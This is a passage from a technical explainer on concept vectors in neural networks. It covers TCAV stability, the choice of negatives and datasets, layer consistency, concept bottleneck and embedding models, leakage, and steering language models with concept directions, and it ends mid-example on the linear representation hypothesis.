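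### Why the score can stay unstable

The TCAV score doesn't settle in the same way, because sensitivities close to zero can keep changing sign. Sensitivities for pictures with similar gradients also change sign together. If these pictures make up a fifth of the zebra pictures, the score can change by 0.2 between runs even if the other sensitivities keep the same sign. Using more zebra pictures doesn't reduce this variation, because every picture in a run shares the same vector.

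In the ResNet-50 layer above, with logistic regression, the fitted standard deviation of the score fell from 0.07 with 10 random pictures to 0.04 with 300. In one layer of a film review classifier built on the language model BERT, the standard deviation levelled off at about 0.15. Few real inputs have a sensitivity of exactly zero, so the score might eventually stabilise if the vector does. In most of these tests, 300 examples were not enough to stabilise it.

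Averaging over several runs works better. Suppose the user has $R$ random pictures and divides them into $s$ separate runs of $R/s$ pictures each. If the variance of one score is $a/N + b$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{R/s} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}$$

Splitting the random pictures across several runs leaves the first term of the variance unchanged and shrinks the second. With 2,000 random pictures and the fitted values for the same ResNet-50 layer, a single run has a variance of about 0.0014, while averaging 40 runs of 50 pictures each lowers it to about 0.00005. In the average, a picture whose sign keeps flipping between runs counts as roughly half a positive one.

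Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise anyone who needs only the score to average it over many runs, each with a modest number of random pictures. If the vector itself is needed, for example to remove a bias from the network, they recommend using the difference of means and putting as many random pictures as possible into one run. This advice addresses only stability. Vectors from very small runs may be so poor that their average score converges to the wrong value, and the difference of means can be stable while responding to something other than the concept, as the tests with replaced backgrounds suggested.

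### "Not striped" has no single meaning

The limit that the vector approaches as examples are added depends on the collection from which the user draws the negatives. Striped pictures have at least one thing in common, but pictures that are "not striped" can show dotted fabric, beaches or faces.

Suppose unit 1 responds to stripes and unit 2 to close-ups of surfaces. The striped examples are close-ups of fabric, with average activations of (1, 1). If the negatives are random photographs, which average (0, 0), the difference of means is (1, 1), which represents "striped close-up". If the negatives are dotted fabrics, which average (0, 1), the difference is (1, 0). The two vectors are 45 degrees apart, although both use the same striped examples. The second is a relative CAV, like those in many of the original TCAV experiments.

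*ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heat maps of concepts, uses examples of the other concepts under study as negatives, so adding a concept can change the vectors of all the others. Schnoor and colleagues point out that both the vector and the TCAV score may depend strongly on the chosen distribution of non-concept examples.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues report this problem in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, then fitted vectors for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 pictures per concept. With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

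But with these better negatives, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. The vector for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vessels, and of zero or less with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this, and conclude that the vectors don't represent their labels. But part of the similarity may be correct, because both sets of examples show vessels and the negatives show none, so both vectors should partly represent the presence of vessels. A user who wants a vector for regularity could use images of irregular vessels as the negatives.

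The TCAV scores were similar with either set of negatives. They were high for irregular features in the malignant category, as a doctor would expect. Since some of the vectors behind these scores could hardly detect their concepts, the agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence that the scores are right.

### The same concept in two datasets

Most users take their examples from a dataset that already has concept labels, called a probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes and two parts of the Broden collection: ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103. For each of 32 common concepts, they fitted one vector per dataset. The middle columns give the probability that the concept classifier ranks a picture with the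 concept above one without it.

| Concept | ADE20k | Pascal | Cosine similarity of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Bag | 79.4% | 75.4% | 0.006 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |
| Average of all 32 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 0.087 |

Each of the two vectors for "rock" detects rocks well in its own dataset, yet they are almost at right angles. Two random vectors in a layer of 512 units would typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so the average similarity is not far above chance.

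One reason is that the same objects appear in different contexts in the two datasets. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room, so a classifier for "bed" can use different clues in each. Sampling probably accounts for some of the gap too, and comparing vectors fitted to two halves of ADE20k would show how much.

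The dataset also changed the explanations that users would read. Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the network's output from the concept labels and listed the most important concepts for each scene. For a hockey arena, the list was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Part of this difference arises because an explanation can only use concepts that the dataset labels.

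Network Dissection had the same problem. Of the 123 units that matched a concept in both ADE20k and Pascal, at least 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One unit was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Few of these units passed the threshold for both of their labels on a single dataset, so units that respond to two concepts explain little of the disagreement.

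Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the probe dataset, using the original network's predictions as labels. If the probe pictures covered everything the network had learned to distinguish, the new layer should reproduce nearly all of the original predictions. It reproduced 75.7% with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. In a similar test on a bird classifier, with probe pictures from the same dataset as the training pictures, it reproduced 89.3%. The test doesn't check any particular concept, but it can show a user that the probe dataset is a poor match before they fit a vector.

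### What agreement between layers would mean

Vectors for "striped" from two layers belong to different spaces, so their angle has no meaning. Nicolson and colleagues compare their effects instead. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

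Adding stripes at the earlier layer and then running $f$ would give the same result as running $f$ first and adding stripes at the later layer.

A single unit shows why this generally fails. Many networks use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose $f$ is a ReLU and $v_1$ adds 2.

| Activation | After ReLU | After adding 2 and then applying ReLU | Change |
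|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same step has three different effects, so no single $v_2$ can match it for all three inputs.

In the general proof, $f$ is smooth. Consistency requires $f(a + v_1) - f(a)$ to equal the same $v_2$ for every $a$. Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives $f'(a + v_1) = f'(a)$, so the slope of $f$ repeats with every step of $v_1$. This means $f$ must be linear, or linear plus a part that repeats with period $v_1$. A network could contain a repeating part, but it would be an odd coincidence if its period matched the vector for stripes.

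This rules out exact agreement for all inputs, but two vectors might nearly agree when a step is small, because most units then stay on the same side of zero. Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured the error, meaning the distance between the two sides of the equation, using steps about 1% as long as a typical activation vector. In a ResNet-50, ordinary vectors for "striped" had a smaller error than random ones but a larger error than vectors optimised to agree, which still had some error. So the layers share part of the concept, and the usual way of fitting CAVs doesn't find the best available match.

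TCAV only needs the two layers to agree about the category's score. By the chain rule, a small step along $v_1$ becomes a step along $J(a)\,v_1$ at the later layer, where $J(a)$ is the matrix of $f$'s derivatives. The sensitivities of one picture at the two layers are therefore

$$\nabla g_k(f(a)) \cdot J(a)\,v_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla g_k(f(a)) \cdot v_2$$

If $J(a)\,v_1$ and $v_2$ point in different directions, the sensitivities can have opposite signs.

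### Scores that contradict each other

To study such contradictions where the right answer was known, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of generated pictures that each contain four shapes with various colours and textures. One category was "solid red squares". A cross takes up one of the four places where such a square could appear, so it should count against this category if it matters at all. The TCAV scores for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In both layers, the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate on new pictures, so their accuracy didn't show which score to trust.

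In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" had a positive influence on both "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer. Earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes for these categories. Neither result matches what a person would expect, which is that stripes favour tigers and not leopards. The vector from the late layer may represent something broader, such as "patterned".

To find out how common contradictions are, Nicolson and colleagues take the layers with significant scores and compute the share $q$ that score above the average for random vectors. Their consistency score is $\lvert 2q - 1 \rvert$. With eight layers, it is 1 if all agree, 0.5 if six disagree with two, and 0 if they split evenly.

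| Network | Average consistency | Even splits | 0.5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on Elements | 0.841 | 5.5% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 on photographs | 0.868 | 2.1% | 14% |

If eight layers each pointed up or down at random, their average agreement would be about 0.27, so the layers agree much more often than by chance. Roughly one in seven results on photographs was still doubtful. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the layers use the same example pictures and can share the same bias.

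Some disagreement may reflect real differences between layers. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match a "car" vector, the early layers produced box-like shapes and the later layers produced recognisable parts of cars. A user interested in whole cars should give more weight to the later layers. For other concepts, earlier layers may work better, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes. In the melanoma network, the vectors for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate towards the output.

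*GCAV* (2025) proposes to make the vectors agree. It compresses each layer's CAV with an autoencoder, a network that learns a short code from which it can rebuild its input. It then trains a mapping into a space meant to be shared by all the layers, which brings the codes of one concept from different layers close together and keeps them away from the codes of vectors fitted to random pictures. Because the training rewards agreement, agreement afterwards is little evidence that the layers represent the same thing. The proof above still applies, so no translation of the shared vector back into the layers can have exactly the same effect everywhere. A more convincing test would check whether the aligned vectors give the right answers on data like Elements.

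### Stripes on the left, stripes on the right

TCAV usually flattens a layer's grid of activations into one long vector, so each channel gets a separate weight at every position, and these weights can differ.

In the earlier example with one channel and two positions, an object on the left gives the activations (1, 0) and one on the right gives (0, 1). Suppose the object is a patch of stripes, plain pictures give (0, 0), and 90% of the striped examples have their stripes on the left. The difference of means is then (0.9, 0.1). A new picture scores 0.9 if its stripes are on the left and 0.1 if they are on the right. A threshold of 0.41, halfway between the average scores of the two groups, would miss pictures with stripes on the right.

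To make this visible, Nicolson and colleagues take the list of weights $v_p$ at each position $p$ and compute its length:

$$S_p = \lVert v_p \rVert$$

The vector's norms at each position in the image are called spatial norms and can be drawn as a map. In the Elements dataset, vectors learned from red shapes on one side of the image had large norms on that side. When either the middle or the edges of striped photographs were greyed out, the norms were larger in the part still visible.

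When the stripes could be anywhere in the image, the map of norms averaged over many vectors was even. But each vector had its own patches of high and low norms, which changed with the random negative examples and cancelled out in the average. Averaging TCAV scores over runs therefore reduces this accidental position dependence as well. A single vector used to change the network's activations still has the patches.

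A vector that weights positions unequally doesn't always change the TCAV score. If the network averages each channel over the grid right after the chosen layer, each channel's gradient is the same at every position. Only the sum of a channel's weights then affects the sensitivity, so (0.9, 0.1) gives the same value as (0.1, 0.9). The score depends on position only if later layers treat positions differently.

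Nicolson and colleagues used this to test a network they trained on Elements, with categories such as "striped triangles on the left". For this category, the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for the right often scored no better than random vectors. The network had learned to use position, and the scores reflected this. They found a similar but smaller difference in ViT-B/16 and describe this result as preliminary.

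In the melanoma network, the norms for medical features were highest in the centre, where the photographs show the lesion. The norms for dark borders were high mainly at the top, which suggests that the examples had most of their borders there. Randomly flipping the pictures improved the classifier's accuracy but left the map of norms almost as lopsided, so the network's activations may also differ between the top and bottom.

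One remedy is to use a vector that gives each channel the same weight at every position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that such vectors generally matched their intended concepts better. The method suits concepts that can appear anywhere, such as "striped", but it would remove the positional information that defines "dark corners".

### Checking a vector before using it

A user can look for all four problems with a few extra fits.

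1. **Sampling.** Fit about 30 vectors, each with new random negatives. Record the cosine similarities between them and the spread of their TCAV scores. Then double the number of negatives. If the vectors become more alike but the scores still vary, average more runs. Repeating the test with different halves of the concept pictures shows whether these are too few.
2. **Examples.** Fit the concept again with another reasonable set of negatives and, if possible, with pictures from another dataset. Compare the old and new vectors with each other, using the similarities from the first check as a baseline. A much lower similarity means that the choice of examples changes what the vector represents. Retraining the last layer, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, helps to choose between datasets.
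3. **Layer.** Compute the score in several layers where the classifier is accurate on new pictures, leaving out any layer after which the network is linear. Compare each score with the average for random vectors in the same layer. If significant scores fall on both sides, report the disagreement instead of picking a layer. In the melanoma network, for instance, "ruler" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, with less than one percentage point between the classifiers' accuracies.
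4. **Position.** Draw the spatial norms of single vectors and of their average. If the average is uneven for a concept that can appear anywhere, flip or shift the example pictures and fit again. For a transformer, where these maps aren't available, fit separate vectors to examples with the concept on the left and on the right, and compare their scores.

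## Training a network so that each concept has its own unit or axis

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) proposes shaping the latent space during training, since the latent space of a trained network may not suit concept vectors. The method gives each concept its own axis in a layer. Concept bottleneck models are stricter, because they give each concept its own unit and base the prediction only on those units.

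### One unit per concept

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The first stage, $g$, turns a picture $x$ into one value per concept. The second stage, $f$, sees only these values. To train both stages together, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, minimise

$$\sum_i \Bigl[ L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\bigr) \Bigr]$$

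where $y_i$ is the right answer for picture $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the true value of concept $j$. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concept values, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. This is joint training. In sequential training, $g$ first learns the concepts alone, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s outputs. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values and meets $g$'s outputs only when the model is in use.

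The main attraction is that a user can correct the model. Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3 using two concepts, a narrowed joint space and bone spurs, with

$$f(\hat{c}) = 0.2 + 1.2\,\hat{c}_{\text{narrow}} + 1.5\,\hat{c}_{\text{spurs}}$$

If $g$ returns 0.9 for narrowing and 0.8 for spurs, the grade is 0.2 + 1.08 + 1.2 = 2.48. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image sets its value to 0, and the grade falls to 1.28. With a concept vector, she would have to choose how far to move the activations, and the move might change something else too.

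Koh and colleagues tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays labeled for ten concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labeled for 112 attributes.

| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

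The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points. Its units mispredicted a bird's attributes 3% of the time, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values, the error in the predicted grades fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, so they show what an expert who made no mistakes could achieve. In a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, correcting the concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

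### One axis per concept

Concept whitening changes a layer in two steps. The first subtracts the mean activation vector $\mu$ and multiplies by a matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Every channel then has variance 1 and no correlation with the others. The second step rotates the axes. If $m_j$ is the average whitened activation vector of the examples of concept $j$, the new axes $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the solution of

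$$\max_{Q^\top Q = I} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \cdot m_j$$

where the $q_j$ are the columns of $Q$ and the constraint keeps them at right angles.

Suppose aeroplanes lie at (1, 2), beds at (2, 1), and two equally large groups of other pictures at (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). The vectors for aeroplanes and beds are only 37 degrees apart, because all four groups lie near one diagonal. Whitening shrinks the data along that diagonal and stretches it along the other, which can put aeroplanes at (1, −1) and beds at (1, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees then moves aeroplanes to (1.41, 0) and beds to (0, 1.41), so each has its own axis.

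The examples can come from a separate dataset, and the module can replace a standard normalisation layer in a trained network. Chen and colleagues report that one further pass through the training data then restores the original accuracy. They also found that, in early layers, the pictures scoring highest on the "aeroplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. The axis is the layer's best approximation to the concept, so it can capture less than its name suggests.

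Whitening also doesn't guarantee that a concept becomes linearly separable. Whitening and rotation are both invertible linear operations, which turn hyperplanes into hyperplanes, so they can't make inseparable examples separable. The layer with tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square already has uncorrelated channels with mean 0 and variance 1. The striped animals average (0, 0), so every rotation gets the same score for "striped". Only further training of the rest of the network could rearrange the animals, and the rotation objective doesn't require that.

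### Bottlenecks made from concept vectors

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a cheaper way to build a bottleneck. The user fits a CAV for each concept in a trained network and projects the activations onto these vectors. With CAVs $v_j$ of length 1, one can use the values

$$\hat{c}_j = a \cdot v_j$$

and train a new output layer on them. The earlier layers stay as they were. Where concept labels are scarce, the text half of a model such as CLIP can supply the vectors from the concepts' names.

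This bottleneck's concept values are only as accurate as its vectors. In the earlier example, the vector for "beard", (1, 0.59), also responded to being male. A clean-shaven man at (0, 1) therefore gets 37% of the "beard" value of a bearded man at (1, 1). A user who corrects the clean-shaven man's value to 0 removes evidence that he is a man.

A model can predict accurately even if its concept vectors don't represent the concepts. If there are as many vectors as channels, and none is a linear combination of the others, the values $\hat{c}_j$ determine the activation vector exactly. A new output layer could then match the old one's predictions even if the vectors were random. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues more generally that task accuracy doesn't show that the projection recovers the concepts, and proposes measuring the projection directly.

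With few concepts, the problem is usually lost accuracy. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) built a post-hoc bottleneck from concept names for a set of computer-generated kitchen scenes. It was right 16% of the time, compared with 67% for an ordinary network. A variant whose output layer can also use the original activations reached 52%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that this extra connection makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck, because the prediction no longer has to pass through the concepts.

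### A stripe value that names the animal

A labelled unit can still carry more than its label. Suppose a bottleneck model has to name four equally common animals using a single concept, "striped". The true value cannot tell a tiger from a zebra, so no model that used only this value could be right more than half the time. But the unit returns a number between 0 and 1, and joint training might produce these values:

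| Animal | True value | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 0.9 |
| Zebra | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cow | 0 | 0.3 |
| Lion | 0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit classifies stripes correctly every time. The second stage can also identify all four animals from the unit's value. A user who reads "striped: 0.7" will think the model is slightly unsure about the stripes, but the number is a code for "zebra". If the user changes it to 1, the correct value for stripes, the model is likely to answer "tiger".

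This is leakage, where the unit carries information beyond its concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found it by training models on the knee X-rays with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The one-concept joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A single unit therefore carried most of the information needed to predict the grade.

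Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps of the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even with independent training. They acknowledge that the heat maps may be part of the problem. The labels may also contribute, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network can get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from its head.

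Margeloiu and colleagues expected little leakage if $g$ learns the concepts before the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a counterexample. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained $g$ on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both were false for every remaining picture. A second stage trained to tell odd digits from even ones using $g$'s outputs should therefore have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

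A soft value depends on how far a picture lies from the concept's boundary, so it also carries some information about the picture's position. The value for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digits vary, and that direction alone can be used to predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Two other remedies also fell short. Mahinpei and colleagues defined a task by three independent concepts, left one out, and added an unlabelled unit in its place, but the unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept. They then used concept whitening on the digits 1, 2 and 3, and could still predict each digit from any axis. Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if one value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second.

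A stronger remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and train $f$ on the true labels. In the animal example, the unit could then indicate only whether the animal has stripes. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together identify where a picture lies in simple data such as digits. A model can be accurate with such concepts, so its accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones for the task.

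### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a unit and the true concept each reveal about the answer. Their score for one concept is

$$\mathrm{CTL} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer and $I$, the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that a value removes. Naming one of four equally common animals takes two bits. The true value of "striped" supplies one bit and the leaking unit supplies both, so its score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A second score measures how much more two units reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

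A model can have this problem even when its concept accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues used pictures of three-dimensional shapes to train two joint models that differed only in $\lambda$. Both models were 100% accurate on the concepts and on the task. When given the true concept values, one model did the task as accurately as a second stage trained on those values, and the other was 67 percentage points less accurate.

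Across eight tests, the leakage score correlated with the accuracy lost in this way, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. Putting more weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never removed it from models with soft values. Leakage rose when the labelled concepts were insufficient for the task, or when $f$ was linear and the task was not. In both cases, $f$ can't fully solve the task using values that carry only concept information. The scores are estimates, though, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of a similar measure depended on the classifier used to compute it.

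### Whether leakage is always bad

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because concept labels are rarely complete. If a dataset has no label for "scales", a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes.

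The test compared two models on the bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. One had a strict bottleneck, and the other, a hybrid, had 500 additional unlabelled units. Hybrids often don't improve when someone corrects their concepts, so Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for answers that were still wrong when every concept was set to its true value. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the strict model 47.6%, and correcting the hybrid's concepts improved its answers. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, about as many as two strict models with different random starting values. Without the penalty, the hybrid and the strict model shared 2.0.

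This is good evidence that a model can carry extra information and still respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that such a model is as interpretable as a strict one. The hybrid's advantage of 26 percentage points came from information outside its 22 concepts, so for many birds the named concepts can't be the whole explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either. But if a strict model's concept values are rounded to 0 or 1, they do determine its prediction, even when they don't determine the bird's actual species.

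### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models make room for extra information inside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors from each picture for every concept $i$: $\hat{c}_i^+$ for the case in which the concept is present and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for the case in which it is absent. From these, the model estimates the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and it passes on the mixture

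$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^-$$

Suppose the vector for "striped" is (2, 0) and the vector for "not striped" is (0, 1), and the model gives stripes a probability of 0.1. The mixture is (0.2, 0.9). If a user sees stripes and sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 0). During training, the model receives such corrections at random so that it learns to respond to them.

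The vectors differ from picture to picture. A tiger's vector for "striped" might be (2, 0) and a zebra's (2, 1), so the second entry identifies the animal and remains after a correction. A correct change therefore no longer turns a zebra into a tiger, as it did in the earlier example. However, the vector labelled "striped" now also contains the species. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts hardly changes these models' accuracy, which suggests that their accuracy depends little on the named concepts.

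They also found that successful corrections can be misleading. Corrections during training always select the vector that matches the concept's true value, so the model can learn to put more information about the answer into that vector than into the other. Correcting a concept then improves the prediction partly because it selects the vector with more of this information. This happened in two of the five datasets they tested.

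Leakage scores need similar care, because a low score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model, from one training run each. The energy-based model's score is so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

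### Splitting a concept without new labels

Hill and colleagues use the extra information in these vectors to look for sub-concepts that nobody labelled. For example, a model trained with the label "contains vegetables" may give onions and carrots different vectors. The procedure, called Concept Splitting, has four steps.

1. Train a concept embedding model and collect its vectors for one concept, keeping pictures with and without the concept apart.
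2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group. This is a network that rebuilds each vector from a few of its many features.
3. Treat each feature as a possible sub-concept, and label the pictures that activate it as positive examples.
4. Train a new, hierarchical model on the original concepts and the discovered ones.

In the hierarchical model, the vector for "contains vegetables" is a weighted sum of the vectors for its sub-concepts. Users can correct the model at either level. But if a user marks onions as present, the model sets the other kinds of vegetable to zero, even if carrots are also present.

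The tests covered handwritten digits, artificial shapes, birds, animals, the generated kitchens and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the first five, the researchers compared the discovered sub-concepts with labels they had held back. The model ranked a picture with the sub-concept above one without it 85% to 93% of the time. A hierarchical model trained without the discovered labels did so 73% to 88% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they leave out every discovered feature that matched no held-back label well.

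ImageNet had no such labels, so CLIP named the sub-concepts and 20 people judged the results. They accepted 61% of the names as examples of the parent concept, compared with 4% of random words. In 55% of cases they agreed that a picture showed its named sub-concept, compared with 1% for random pictures. Many of the features are therefore meaningful, but a user has to look at a feature's pictures before relying on it.

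The extra level had little effect on accuracy:

| Model | Digits | Birds | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| Concept bottleneck | 23% | 65% | 66% |
| Concept embedding | 92% | 76% | 66% |
| Hierarchical | 92% | 74% | 65% |

Correcting sub-concepts often improved the predictions, though some corrections did nothing or made them slightly worse.

### What the built-in concepts cost

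With TCAV, a user can test a new concept on a finished network at any time. A standard bottleneck model needs its concepts before training, and a label for each of them on every training picture. For the knee X-rays, that meant more than 360,000 labels. Adding a concept later requires retraining. Koh and colleagues argue that the labels can partly make up for this work by reducing the number of training pictures needed. Their sequential model matched the ordinary network on the X-rays with about a quarter of the training pictures, but they found no such reduction on the birds. Concept whitening needs fewer labels because it only requires a separate set of examples for each concept, and Concept Splitting reduces the number of concepts that people must label.

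The other drawback is that the explanation applies only to the new network. A bottleneck model trained on the same X-rays can't explain why a hospital's existing system graded a knee as severe, because the two models may reach the same grade in different ways. A post-hoc bottleneck keeps most of the old network but makes its predictions with a new output layer, so that layer's weights explain the new predictions rather than the original ones.

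## Concept vectors in language models

Retraining a large language model around a fixed list of concepts would be expensive, so researchers mostly fit concept vectors to already trained models, as TCAV does for image classifiers. They use the vectors to detect concepts in texts and to steer models, which means changing what they write.

### From contrasting texts to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer computes an activation vector for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The usual method for finding a concept vector still applies, except that the user must also choose which token's vector represents the text.

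1. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect and steer concepts, has a language model answer instructions, sometimes normally and sometimes with a given concept worked in. The prompt for the second kind asks the model to avoid words from the concept's definition, so a vector can't succeed just by detecting those words.
2. Run the texts through the model and record activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
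3. Fit a linear classifier or compute the difference of means.

To steer the model, one adds the vector $V$, multiplied by a chosen strength $a$, to every token's activation vector $h$ at that layer, as in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025):

$$h \leftarrow h + aV$$

The later layers then continue from the changed activations.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the difference of means is the best vector for steering if the layer encodes the concept linearly. Nobody knows the exact weights with which the rest of the model reads the concept. Steering along any other direction would fail to have the intended effect under some weights that fit the data, whereas the difference of means has a positive effect under all of them. But this guarantee covers only the chosen concept,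 so in the earlier example with beards, the difference of means would add some "male" as well as some beard. For classifiers, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour features that are unfaithful under intervention.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that language models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) found that researchers had used the phrase for three different claims.

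1. The concept occupies one dimension. The step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and to every other step that changes only gender.
2. A linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
3. Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts as they were.

They state these claims exactly for the model's last step, in which it turns a context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$ and compares it with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$:

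$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\bigl(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\bigr)$$

A concept $W$, such as male or female, has the direction $\bar\gamma_W$ if $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, and the difference for every other such pair, is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma_W$. The second claim then follows. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \bigl(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\bigr) = \alpha \, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma_W$$

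where the positive number $\alpha$ can differ from pair to pair. So a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds of the concept, with $\bar\gamma_W$ as the weights.

Steering needs a different vector, $\bar\lambda_W$. Adding it to $\lambda(x)$ must raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting any concept $Z$ that can vary freely of gender, such as English or French. This requires

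$$\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

Suppose the words have these vectors:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (0.6, 0.8) | reine (1.6, 0.8) |

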